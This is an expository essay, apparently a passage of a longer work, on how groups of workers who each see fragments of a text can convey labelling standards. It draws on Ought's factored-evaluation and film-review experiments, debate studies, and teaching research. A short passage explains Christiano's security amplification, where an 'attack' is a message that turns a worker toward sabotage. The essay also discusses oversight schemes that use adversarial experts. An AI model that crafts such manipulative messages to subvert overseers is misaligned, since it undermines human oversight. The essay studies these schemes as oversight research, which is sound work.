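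Oracles also contributed to the switch to factored evaluation. Someone has to decide which branches to leave to ordinary participants. Ought noticed that if an opponent chose the branches, and won by finding one where splitting fails, the experiment would resemble a contest between two experts before a judge.

The switch didn't solve the problem of size. Ought describes one tree in a factored evaluation experiment that ran for more than two months without answering its original question. By then, 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments for 42 sub-questions. Ought then introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This saves a lot of work when one passage can settle the experts' disagreement, but if they disagree about the tone of a whole review, no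 single path contains the evidence.

### Meta-execution: taking a sentence apart

Readers in the film-review tree still see 200 characters at a time, enough for a sentence or two. They would see far less in meta-execution, the scheme from Ought's taxonomy that hides even the words. To choose the next action in a workspace, the software starts a new tree with the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is a pointer to that workspace. The workers in this tree decide on the action together, instead of one person choosing it.

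They see the workspace only in fragments, which range from "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3" to single letters. In Ought's example, the first two letters are R and e, so the hidden question presumably starts with "Read", as in Ought's sample task of reading a book and explaining why somebody in it did something. The new tree's answer is one action in the old tree, and the process starts again for the next action.

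If choosing each action takes only 20 workspaces, the 2,009 workspaces of the film-review tree become about 40,000, or 1,000 hours of work. Ought's taxonomy does not cover ways of reducing the number of calls to workers, because it is about what such systems could do in principle.

Meta-execution is meant to improve safety as well as make recorded actions reusable. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano uses "attack" to mean a message that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that she should sabotage the group. If short, simple questions can't contain an attack, a group whose members see only such questions should be harder to attack than any one member.

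To make "simple" precise, Christiano imagines a process that generates questions at random. If µ(Q) is the probability that it produces question Q, the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so more probable questions are simpler. Half the time, the process picks a random question and outputs one of its sub-questions. A sub-question that could have come from many parents is therefore more probable, which makes it simpler. If each question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is sure to be simpler than its parent only when nobody could guess the parent from it with better than a 1 in 32 chance, which means it has to drop about 5 bits of information about the parent. Christiano expects that a better definition exists.

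This requirement conflicts with learning from examples. According to Christiano, a good sub-question reveals little about the question it came from. But a passage from a film review is useful to the group mainly because of how it relates to the rest of the review and to the other thirty-nine reviews.

Christiano acknowledges a similar drawback. A translator who has learned from many pairs of English and French sentences may be able to use what she knows only by translating. Meta-execution would have her group translate a sentence that none of them has seen whole, and he says quality would fall. After enough rounds, the workers might not know French at all and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. He still proposes splitting the task, hoping that a group of such limited workers could learn to use outside information, including human expertise.

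### Patterns that no single piece contains

Enough workers could do all the reading, merging and voting, but they may still miss information that depends on the relation between two passages. Suppose the reviewer calls the plot a mess in passage 1 and mentions in passage 14 that he has seen the film three times. A person who reads both may recognise grudging respect. In the tree, the first reader reports a complaint, and the other may not mention the three viewings. Even if she does, neighbouring passages merge first, so no worker can see both facts until the fourth round of merging. By then, each 100-character message covers eight passages, which leaves about 12 characters for each.

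Ought ran into a similar problem in 2020. The context a judge needed was sometimes scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a paragraph could sound approving even though none of its sentences did.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, define this loss for language models that divide a long text among themselves. They compare a system's score with the best possible score and trace the shortfall to three sources. Task loss remains even if every reader writes the best reply the message format permits and an ideal merger combines the replies. Aggregator loss comes from a merger that falls short of that ideal, and model loss comes from the readers' mistakes. If each loss is the negative logarithm of a ratio of scores, the three add up to the total loss.

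Splitting long inputs often helped in their experiments. Weaker models that each read a chunk could beat GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, reading everything at once, because a single model's errors grew faster than the length of the text. The exception was tasks that depended heavily on links between chunks. When task loss dominates, which Xu and colleagues call the "silo effect", the score stays below the best possible one however good the models are.

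The size of the task loss depends on what the readers report. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with finding the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one reader has 3, 7 and 9, and another has 4, 6 and 8. If each reports her own second smallest number, the merger receives 7 and 6, and the right answer, 4, doesn't reach it. If each reports her two smallest numbers, the merger receives 3, 7, 4 and 6 and can find the answer. In their system, a separate planner model rewrites the readers' instructions to make this kind of change.

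Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied a simpler case in which one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what arrived. If there are two equally likely types of connector, each agent must put the chance of a match at 50 per cent, whatever type it sees, so exchanging these estimates tells them nothing. If they exchange the types instead, they learn whether the connectors match. In the full test, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed on the specifications, the model that read them was right in all 60.

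Probability reports can work well when the pieces of evidence are independent. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each had a reading from a sensor that was right 70 per cent of the time. The sensors erred independently, so the agents' probabilities were enough to work out the exact answer. A film review would split just as easily if each passage were an independent sign of how much the reviewer liked the film. But the complaint and the three viewings aren't independent, because each changes what the other means.

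### Whether more workers could recover them

Adding workers who ask the same question and send the same kind of reply wouldn't bring such a pattern back. Task loss assumes perfect readers and a perfect merger already, so voting can't reduce it. Chu and Shen tested this loss by giving each of two agents a noisy sensor reading and one bit of a code, where the bits meant something only in combination. They calculated in advance how much accuracy the probability reports would cost in nine versions of the task. For the larger of their two main models, Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction every time. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.)

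Workers can still follow the pointers back to the passages, though, and ask a different question. Someone who suspects that repeat viewings matter can have every reader look for them. A 100-character question can name perhaps five such traits, so checking all 41 reviews for twenty traits would take four passes through the tree, or 8,036 workspaces and about 200 hours. In this case, the pattern was missing only because nobody had spent the time to ask the right question, and more work could recover it. Ought's expectation that more time would have solved the SAT questions is consistent with this, since workers can tell from an SAT question what to look for.

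With the forty reviews, someone first has to draw up the list of traits, and the best way is to compare the reviews. Chu and Shen's lookup task shows how much it helps to know what to ask for. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other had an error code that picked out one of them. With messages capped at 64 tokens, the final answer was right in all 100 cases when the agent with the code spoke first, but in 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. In theory, sending a 64-entry table takes on the order of 64 bits if the sender doesn't know which entry matters. If she does, 6 bits for the code and 1 for the reply are enough. A worker at the top of the film-review tree has no code to send, because she doesn't yet know which details set the labeller's standard apart.

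The group could skip the list and compare the texts directly. If each workspace shows 100 characters from one review beside 100 from another, comparing two whole reviews takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 workspaces. The 41 reviews form 820 pairs, so comparing them all would take about two million workspaces and more than 51,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work for one person. Workers would still catch only what is visible in two fragments of about a sentence each, and would miss anything that takes three reviews to see.

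So adding workers can recover the lost patterns only when the workers can say what they're looking for, or when the pattern is small enough to fit on one screen. Recognising grudging respect may be like Christiano's example of translation, a skill that a reader can use only with the whole text in front of her. If it is, extra workers can't replace that reader. Christiano offers the example as an argument and reports no experiment, so we don't know how much of a labeller's standard is like this.

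## Quotations: the film-review experiment

Someone who has read a whole review can send only the lines that seem most telling. The receiver gets the critic's exact words without the lines around them. In January 2020, Ought reported an experiment in which judges had to decide whether claims about film reviews were true, and no judge saw more of a review than a few short quotations. The experiment was meant to test whether people can check an argument one step at a time. It is also the closest Ought's published work comes to comparing showing with telling, because some judges saw the critic's words while others saw an expert's statements about them.

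### How the experiment worked

In 2019, judges asked the experts questions, and Ought found that neither its participants nor its own staff could easily come up with good strategies. William Saunders, then a research intern at Ought, suggested having the experts write a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. The 2020 experiment took a similar approach, so its judges asked no questions and only assessed what the experts had written.

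For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen review and wrote a claim about it, called the root claim. One example is that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure that the claim was true, or at least 90 per cent sure that it was false, and this estimate served as the answer key. She then had to find support for the claim in the review, even if she believed it to be false. (Ought describes the texts as Roger Ebert's reviews, although other critics on his website wrote some of them.)

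The expert arranged the support in a claim tree, which judges assessed at three depths:

- At depth 0, they saw the root claim alone.
- At depth 1, the root claim came with quotations from the review that supported it.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own supporting quotations.

At depths 1 and 2, a second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which were further quotations chosen to show that a claim lacked support or that the first expert had taken a line out of context. The second expert could not add any explanation. A judge weighing quotations saw at most 200 characters on each side.

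Each judge saw only one step of a tree. At depth 2, some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals and estimated the probability that it was true. Others saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated the probability that the root claim was true, assuming all the subclaims were. Every judge also wrote an explanation.

Ought built trees for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Of the 2,722 judgments, 826 were at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The trees had 207 steps in total at depth 2, or about four each.

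### From judgments to a verdict

Ought combined several judgments of one step by taking a percentile of them. If four judges gave 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent and the 50th is 25 per cent. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. Ought then called a step valid if the combined figure was above a set threshold.

A tree counted as valid only if all its steps were valid, a rule known as "weakest-link" semantics. This suits an experiment in which some experts argue for false claims, because an argument for a false conclusion needs at least one bad step. But it also makes true claims hard to establish. If judges accepted each step of a sound five-step argument 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would accept the whole argument only 59 per cent of the time.

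Three measures describe the verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision, which meant accepting as few false claims as possible.

### Results

Without evidence, at depth 0, the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is well within the range of chance. So they couldn't tell from the claims alone which were true, whereas test takers who hadn't read the passage could often work out SAT answers from the questions alone.

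For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall with precision above 80 per cent.

| Depth | Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

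The published counts add up to 51 at depths 0 and 1 but to 49 at depth 2, although the analysis was supposed to cover the same 49 trees throughout. The rows therefore don't cover exactly the same claims, but the difference is too small to change the overall result. Calling every claim false would give an accuracy of 0.51.

Depth 1 is the purer form of showing, since the judge reads only the critic's words and the claim. At depth 2, the judge of the root claim reads the expert's subclaims, which is a form of telling. Depth 2 did better, but only by accepting one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Some depth 2 judges also had more to read, because the limit on subclaims was higher than the limit on quotations. Ought concluded that its results don't show whether the two depths really differ.

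All these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data and then tested them on the same data. The depth-2 setting is also odd. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is practically the lowest one, so a claim usually failed if any one of the roughly 32 judgments in its tree rated a step very unlikely. The number of judges also varied from step to step, and steps with more judges were more likely to fail under this rule simply because they had more chances of getting a very low rating.

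With other settings, depth 2 looks much worse. The counts in the last three rows are worked back from the published ratios.

| Percentile and threshold (depth 2) | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
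| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 per cent looks like a more natural choice than the fitted setting, but it let through about a third of the false claims. Precision and accuracy were high at only a few of the settings, which is why Ought called the method brittle.

The weakest step of each tree gives better evidence that the judges noticed something. Nine of the 25 false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile judgment was below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 true claims. If the researchers had fixed that cut-off in advance, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. They hadn't, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but bad arguments do seem to have contained steps that people could recognise as bad from a small screen of text.

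Judges disagreed widely about almost every step but tended towards belief. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, including those that led to claims the experts knew to be false. Some true claims convinced nearly all the judges, but they never agreed as strongly that a false claim was false. The experts also thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges did, as one would expect if a quotation sounds most convincing to people who haven't read the rest of the text.

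### What the quotations left out

To understand the mistakes, Ought examined those that occurred with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false positives, which are false claims that the method accepted, and 12 false negatives, which are true claims that it rejected. (The published precision at this setting implies eight false positives.)

Many claims followed a pattern that the report writes in terms of probabilities. If *S* is a false claim, *q* a short quotation and *t* the full text of the review, then

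P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A reader of the quotation alone should think the claim more likely than not, while a reader of the whole review should think it very unlikely. The second expert had to find a quotation of at most 200 characters that had the same effect as the whole review. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was scattered throughout the review.

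Scattered context is hard to quote because a short rebuttal has room for only part of it. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 in favour, and 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so the rest of the review has to cut the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose it contains four separate hints that each halve the odds. All four together bring the judge down to about 9 per cent. A rebuttal with room for one hint leaves her at 43 per cent, and room for two hints leaves her at 27 per cent, which is still above the threshold in the best depth-2 setting.

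One review was of a film about a secret group of anarchists who take revenge on corporations. Ought's simplified version of the false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported this with the lines "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The critic was using "kids" and "brats" as insults for immature adults, which a reader of the whole review can tell from details such as one activist having finished college. A judge who sees only the two lines has little reason to read them that way.

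This claim may have been easier to rebut than Ought suggests, because the review calls one of the activists a "Stanford-trained former aid worker", a 34-character phrase. That establishes his age, though a judge would still have to guess the others' ages. The misleading quotations are a problem even when nobody means to deceive. If each reader in a group sees a single 200-character passage, the one who gets the passage about brats may pass it on in good faith, and nobody who receives it will have the rest of the review to correct the impression.

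True claims were hard to support with quotations when the evidence was indirect. A critic may convey that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. Ought's main example is a paragraph about Ruth, the heroine of a film in which somebody breaks into her house. The critic describes how she puts up with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a man revving his truck in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. According to Ought's report, no single sentence gives much indication of how good the film is, but the paragraph as a whole is positive.

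The paragraph is about 750 characters long, and its first sentence alone, at 222 characters, is too long for a supporting quotation. If an expert quotes the scene in the bar, the judge learns only that Ruth had a bad evening. An expert could easily have supported a claim about the overall verdict with one short line, because the critic later says outright that the film is "worth seeing". Claims about the paragraph's effect on a reader, such as the sympathy it builds for Ruth, are harder to support with quotations. A labeller with an unusual sense of "admiring" may well have been responding to such effects.

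Another claim failed because a quotation can't show that something is missing. It said that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world although China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
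- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

These seem to establish the root claim, but the argument is missing a claim that the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular. He was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice the gap, and Ought says the second expert could not point it out because no line in the review states it. The text appears to be Ebert's review of a drama about one Chinese family, in which he writes that the director "stands apart from all the political currents". That line might have made some judges hesitate, but they would still have had to work out for themselves which piece of the argument was missing.

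### Other explanations for the errors

The cases above suggest that short quotations can't convey what a whole text does. But other things also went wrong. Ought listed every cause that seemed to contribute substantially to each error, so a tree can appear under several causes.

| Error | Cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted (9 trees) | Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 |
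| | A single step was too complex | 8 |
| | Evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| | The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| | The second expert chose poor rebuttals | 2 |
| True claim rejected (12 trees) | Evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 |
| | It was unclear whether the root claim was true | 5 |
| | The tree gave unclear evidence | 3 |
| | The claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 |
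| | Subclaims were too specific | 3 |

The original lists number the trees, so readers can see which causes occurred together. Five of the six true claims with ambiguous or indirect evidence had at least one other fault. All three false claims with ambiguous or figurative evidence also had other faults, since two were not necessarily false and the third had poor rebuttals. Very few errors, then, came from hard-to-quote evidence alone. The argument that quotations lose the effect of a whole passage rests mostly on the examples, which are persuasive but few.

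Badly chosen claims explain much of the rest. In eight of the 21 errors, it wasn't clear whether the root claim was true or false, so the answer key may have been wrong and the judges right. Better quality control would presumably have removed many of these cases. It would have helped less with the false claims, five of which had no listed fault in the claim or the rebuttals. In all five, judges overlooked missing evidence, and in four the step was also complex.

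Ought took the disagreement among judges as a sign that the task was unclear, and it had changed the instructions slightly while collecting data. It considered starting again with a simpler task, such as arguments about arithmetic. Unclear instructions can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because judges did agree about some true claims. More likely, people agree when the quotation nearly states the claim, and otherwise fill in the missing context from their own experience, which differs from person to person. The report has no data that would separate these two sources of disagreement.

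The choice of claims probably made the task easier. The same expert wrote both the claim and the argument for it, with instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. These experts worked for Ought and knew the experiment's purpose. The small trees also forced them to stay close to the text, so the results are weak evidence about claims that take several steps of inference.

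### Remedies that nobody had tested

For false claims, Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims of her own, each with supporting quotations and a rebuttal. She could then have written that nothing in the four subclaims shows what the reviewer was glad about. Ought also proposed simpler steps and more practice for judges. For true claims, it planned to have several people check each root claim and to build larger trees, which would leave room to discuss nuances such as the tone of the paragraph about Ruth. Ought had not tested any of these changes when it published the report, and said it couldn't be confident that they would work.

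Experiments with debate give some reason to doubt that explanations will help. In debate, opponents argue for different answers before a judge, who usually sees the whole exchange rather than one step of it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) gave human judges 90 seconds with a passage, along with arguments and text snippets. The arguments and snippets did not help the judges answer the questions. One question was what showed the modesty of a space pilot named Si. The argument for the right answer explains how the numbered snippets fit together. Si looks up to the bar he is sitting in, is taken aback when a woman recognises him, and plays down what he has done. Ought wanted to let its second experts give much the same kind of help.

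A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed a second round of argument and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment. To isolate the effect of the arguments, it compared judges who saw the passage, snippets and arguments with judges who saw only the passage and snippets. Again, the arguments did not help judges answer the questions.

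The judges in both studies could look at the passage, so the arguments could help only by adding to what the judges read for themselves. Ought's judges never saw the review, so an explanation might have helped them more. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested judges in a situation closer to theirs. Language models debated the answer to a question about a short story that the judge hadn't read. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the judge was instructed not to trust any others. More persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. So explanations can be useful to someone who has only quotations to go on, at least when they hear both sides in full.

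Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would reliably settle a wider range of claims than a tree of depth 2. If each claim has three subclaims, a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and checking one claim with seven or eight judges per step takes about 900 judgments. Under the weakest-link rule, a sound argument of that size would pass only about 30 per cent of the time if each step had a 99 per cent chance of passing. For the argument to pass 90 per cent of the time, each step would need a chance of about 99.9 per cent. With judges who disagreed as much as these did, deeper trees would need a more forgiving rule, which would let in more false claims.

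Owain Evans, one of the researchers, shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). In a later comment, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, wrote that the experiments were not "very conclusive" and asked what had become of the promised follow-up, since he could find no later update. The comment had no reply. Ought's list of posts after this report includes ones on fundraising, forecasting, its AI research assistant Elicit, and why machine learning systems should be supervised by their process instead of their outcomes.

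### Evidence for a claim and examples of a standard

The judges received quotations as evidence for one claim about one review, and they didn't have to apply what they had learned to another text. A worker who receives a line from review #7 with the label "admiring", by contrast, must infer what in the review earned the label and then look for it in review #41. The experiment didn't measure this kind of learning, so even perfect scores would not have shown that quotations can teach a standard.

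Poor scores don't show the opposite, either. A line that misleads a judge about one review may still be useful among several others. A dozen lines of grudging respect, each ambiguous alone, might make the common trait obvious. But at 200 characters each, they total 2,400 characters, six times what a worker with a 400-character limit can read.

The sender's motives differ too. Half of the experts' claims were false, and the strict rule existed to catch them. A worker who passes on an example is trying to help, so the true claims are the better comparison. At the fitted setting, the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, but many of those rejections came from strictness that would be unnecessary if every sender were honest.

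In one respect, quoting was easier in the experiment than it would be with the forty reviews. The experts had read the whole text and had a claim to support, such as that a film takes a progressive stance on gender relations, so they knew which lines to look for. Nobody has put the labeller's standard into words, so a worker trying to convey it must pick lines from an admiring review without knowing which of them led the labeller to call it admiring.

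## Summaries: replacing examples with a description

A worker who can't send forty reviews and doesn't know which lines to quote can try to describe what the admiring ones have in common. Her summary works if a reader who has seen only the summary labels new reviews the same way as a reader who has seen all forty. An experimenter could test this by giving both readers the same new reviews and counting how often they disagree. The reviews have to be new because a bare list of the forty labels would pass a test on the original forty.

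### A rule and its mistakes

The minimum description length principle is a standard way in statistics to weigh a description against the cases it gets wrong. Under it, the best account of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the shortest message. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the simplest version as a sum, L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis (here, the rule) and L(D|H) is the length of the data, mostly corrections, for a receiver who already has the rule. *Extending the Use of MDL for High-Dimensional Problems* (2022) calls the two parts the fitted model and the residuals, and notes that together they recover the data completely.

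Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe this two-part code as a message from Alice to Bob. Alice knows the labels of some items, and Bob has the items without the labels. She sends a rule *θ* and then whatever Bob needs to correct its guesses, choosing the rule that makes the total shortest:

*L* = min*θ* { L(*θ*) − log *Qθ*(labels | items) }

*Qθ* is the probability that the rule assigns to the true labels. If the rule is certain and always right, the second term is zero. A longer rule is worth sending only if it shortens the corrections by more than its extra length.

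In the running example, a worker has 200 characters for content. This invented summary fills them exactly, with a rule of 60 characters and two exceptions of 70 each, counting the space in front:

- Admiring when the critic respects the film, even grudgingly.
- Not admiring if the praise goes only to the lead actor's performance.
- A review that mocks the film still counts if the critic rewatched it.

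One 200-character quotation from each of the forty reviews would take 8,000 characters, forty times as much.

By the strict accounting, however, this summary is too long. Suppose the rule alone mislabels one review in ten, and the two exceptions correct all of those mistakes. Alice could replace the exceptions with a list of corrections such as "#12 no", at about seven characters each. She could also drop the rule and send one letter per review.

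| Message (characters) | 40 reviews | 200 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter per review | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Rule and a list of its mistakes | 88 | 200 | 760 |
| Rule and both exceptions | 200 | 200 | 200 |

For forty reviews, the plain list of letters is shortest. The exceptions save space only beyond 200 reviews. This is a reason to be cautious about them, because with four mistakes in forty reviews, each exception rests on two cases. The labeller may really have discounted praise for a lead actor, or she may have been tired both times it came up.

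But Alice's method assumes that Bob has the reviews. The worker who has to label #41 hasn't seen #12, so "#12 no" is useless to her, though she can at least apply the rule and the exceptions to #41. Workers therefore have a reason to send more than the shortest code, but they risk passing on a coincidence as a habit.

There is some evidence that short descriptions carry over to new cases. Yang and colleagues study a second code in which nobody writes a rule down. Alice and Bob start with identical neural networks. Bob's network predicts a batch of labels, Alice sends what he needs to correct them, and both retrain on the result before moving to the next batch. Yang and colleagues measure the finished network's complexity by how much longer this code is than one that codes all the labels under that network. On two standard sets of images, this measure had correlations above 0.9 with the gap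 between performance on training images and on new ones. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether a preference for simple explanations holds for very large networks. Either way, their second code wouldn't help Ought's workers, since it needs two identical learners who both go through every example.

### When the exceptions multiply

The summary has room for two exceptions. Including ten would bring it to 760 characters, nearly four times the space available, and including one per review would bring it to 2,860. The longest version would still be much shorter than the quotations, but the worker would be describing the reviews one at a time and would have no general rule to pass on.

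Workers can handle a longer list by splitting it, and they have to split even the short one because a summary that fills the content space leaves no room for the new review. Each line fits into the 100 characters reserved for the question, so a worker can send each line down its own tree as a question about #41. Each tree takes 49 workspaces, so the three lines take 147, and a rule with ten exceptions (eleven lines) takes 539.

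This works as long as the lines don't interact. Suppose review #41 mocks the film, praises only the lead actor, and comes from a critic who has seen the film twice. The review counts as admiring under one exception but not under the other. The summary doesn't state which exception takes precedence, and the sender would need more characters to add that.

### How many examples a rule is worth

The comparison also works in the other direction, by counting the examples that would replace a rule. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, start from a class of possible rules that the learner knows in advance. A teaching sequence for one of those rules is a series of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension is the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class, if she always picks the shortest sequence:

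TD(*C*) = max over rules *c* in *C* of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for *c*)

One of their worked cases uses five yes-or-no traits. A rule in this class lists some traits that an item must have or must lack and ignores the others. With film reviews as an invented illustration, let the rule be "Admiring if it praises the acting, recommends the film and doesn't call it long." Five examples are enough to teach it:

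| Review | Calls it long | Praises the acting | Retells the plot | Names the director | Recommends it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | no | no | yes | admiring |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | admiring |
| C | yes | yes | no | no | yes | not admiring |
| D | no | no | no | no | yes | not admiring |
| E | no | yes | no | no | no | not admiring |

Reviews A and B are both labeled admiring even though they differ on the plot and the director, so neither of those traits can matter. Each of the other three reviews differs from A in only one trait and has a different label, so that trait must matter. Each of the five traits can be required, forbidden or ignored, so the learner started with 243 possible rules and now has one left.

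Four examples would not be enough, because the teacher needs two admiring reviews to rule out the irrelevant traits and one counterexample for each trait that matters. Goldman and Kearns prove that when *r* of *n* traits matter, the teacher needs *r* + 2 or *n* + 1 examples, whichever is smaller.

Sending these five reviews whole would take 25,000 characters, while the sentence that states the rule takes 80. The examples also have to be well chosen, but forty reviews that a labeller happened to read may not include a pair that differs in just one trait.

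Examples are an especially long way to show that a rule has no exceptions. Goldman and Kearns describe a class of rules in which one accepts every item and each of the others accepts all but one. To teach the rule without exceptions for forty reviews, the teacher has to show all forty, since any review she leaves out might be the exception. She could instead write "no exceptions", which takes 13 characters. If the learner knows that there is an exception, the teacher only has to show that one review.

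The teaching dimension assumes that the learner never keeps a rule that an example contradicts, can see every relevant trait, and knows what form the rule takes. Goldman and Kearns point out that if a rule may consist of several alternatives, such as "praises the acting or recommends the film", the learner has to know how many there are. Examples can force her to add an alternative, but they can't stop her from adding more.

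The learner also takes no hints from the teacher's choice of examples. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner who is consistent in this way. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree on a code that conveys the rule through the choice of examples.

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, a study with 151 participants, teachers made necklaces to convey patterns that a learner could reuse. Their necklaces were simpler than ones chosen at random from those containing the pattern. A learner who expects simple examples can rule out more possibilities than the labels alone allow, so she may need fewer examples. But the same expectation can mislead her if the true rule is complicated.

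### Learning from words alone

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) tested almost exactly what a summary has to do. They recruited 224 people online and paired them as teacher and student. The teacher clicked through 50 drawings of flowers, bugs, birds, fish or trees to find out which ones belonged to a species with a made-up name, then explained the species to the student in a chat. Both then labelled the same 50 new drawings without access to the chat. There were 50 species, some defined by a simple rule, such as bugs without wings, and others by a combined one, such as flowers with purple petals or thorns.

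Students were on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, which is two or three drawings out of 50. They also spent 57 seconds less on each species. The time saving is less certain than the accuracy difference, because teachers had to click on every drawing even after working out the rule.

Agreement matters more than accuracy for the forty reviews, because the workers have to reproduce one person's labels. On average, a student and her own teacher disagreed on 11.1 of the 50 new drawings. A student disagreed with other teachers of the same species on about 13.5, and with teachers chosen at random on 19.9. So students picked up some of their teacher's personal understanding from her words, including her mistakes. But they still disagreed with her on more than one drawing in five, even though the features had everyday names and the students could ask questions.

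About half of the messages about the species were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth" or a sentence beginning with "all" or "some". Few teachers listed the creatures they had seen, though they could have. The largest gaps between teacher and student came from a few teachers who worded their messages oddly. One described wingless bugs as "like a worm" and never mentioned wings.

### Words against demonstration

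Chopra and colleagues compared students who had words with teachers who had examples, but had no group of students who learned from examples a teacher had picked. Sumers, Ho, Hawkins and Griffiths added a comparison of this kind in 2023, in a second paper called *Show or Tell?*. Learners in their game had eight seconds to steer a figure around a field and collect objects. Some objects added a point and others subtracted one, depending on their colour, their shape and whether they were solid or hollow. The teacher could see the values, and between rounds she either typed a message or played the round herself while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say which of the eight kinds of object were good.

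Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners who got messages knew more at the end than those who watched, and their advantage was larger for more complex rules. One teacher wrote "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", a 41-character description of a rule that a learner could easily miss by watching. Learners who watched tended to settle on something simpler than the true rule, though the evidence for this was weaker.

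In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see where the good objects were but not what they looked like. Demonstrations worked as well as before. Three-quarters of all demonstrations collected the highest possible score, which a teacher can do without knowing about colours. Messages got much worse because teachers who couldn't name a colour or shape wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative". They typed more, but their learners understood less. Even with the simplest rule, these pairs scored lower than the pairs who used demonstrations.

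*Show or Tell?* (2020) found a similar weakness in explanations when teacher and learner saw different things. The 2023 experiments suggest this is because short messages work when both sides have a name for the feature that matters. Participants' ratings of the game's difficulty under the harder rule also fit the 2020 suggestion that demonstrating leaves most of the work to the learner.

The game helped the writers in two ways. They saw what their learner did in every round and could correct a misunderstanding in the next message, whereas the author of a summary in a tree never finds out how others use it. The rules were also combinations of three visible features. The researchers point out that teachers of music, dance and cooking rely on demonstration even though these fields have large vocabularies.

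### Ten words or two pictures

Neither of these experiments limited the length of a message. *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers, 2019), an early attempt to model the choice between words and pictures, assumes that words are best for setting rough limits on a category and examples for making finer adjustments. Moskvichev and co-authors later ran three experiments, which the news article *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023) introduces to general readers. Teachers learned to tell two types of fish apart, for example by how wide the mouth was open, and then prepared material for students they never met.

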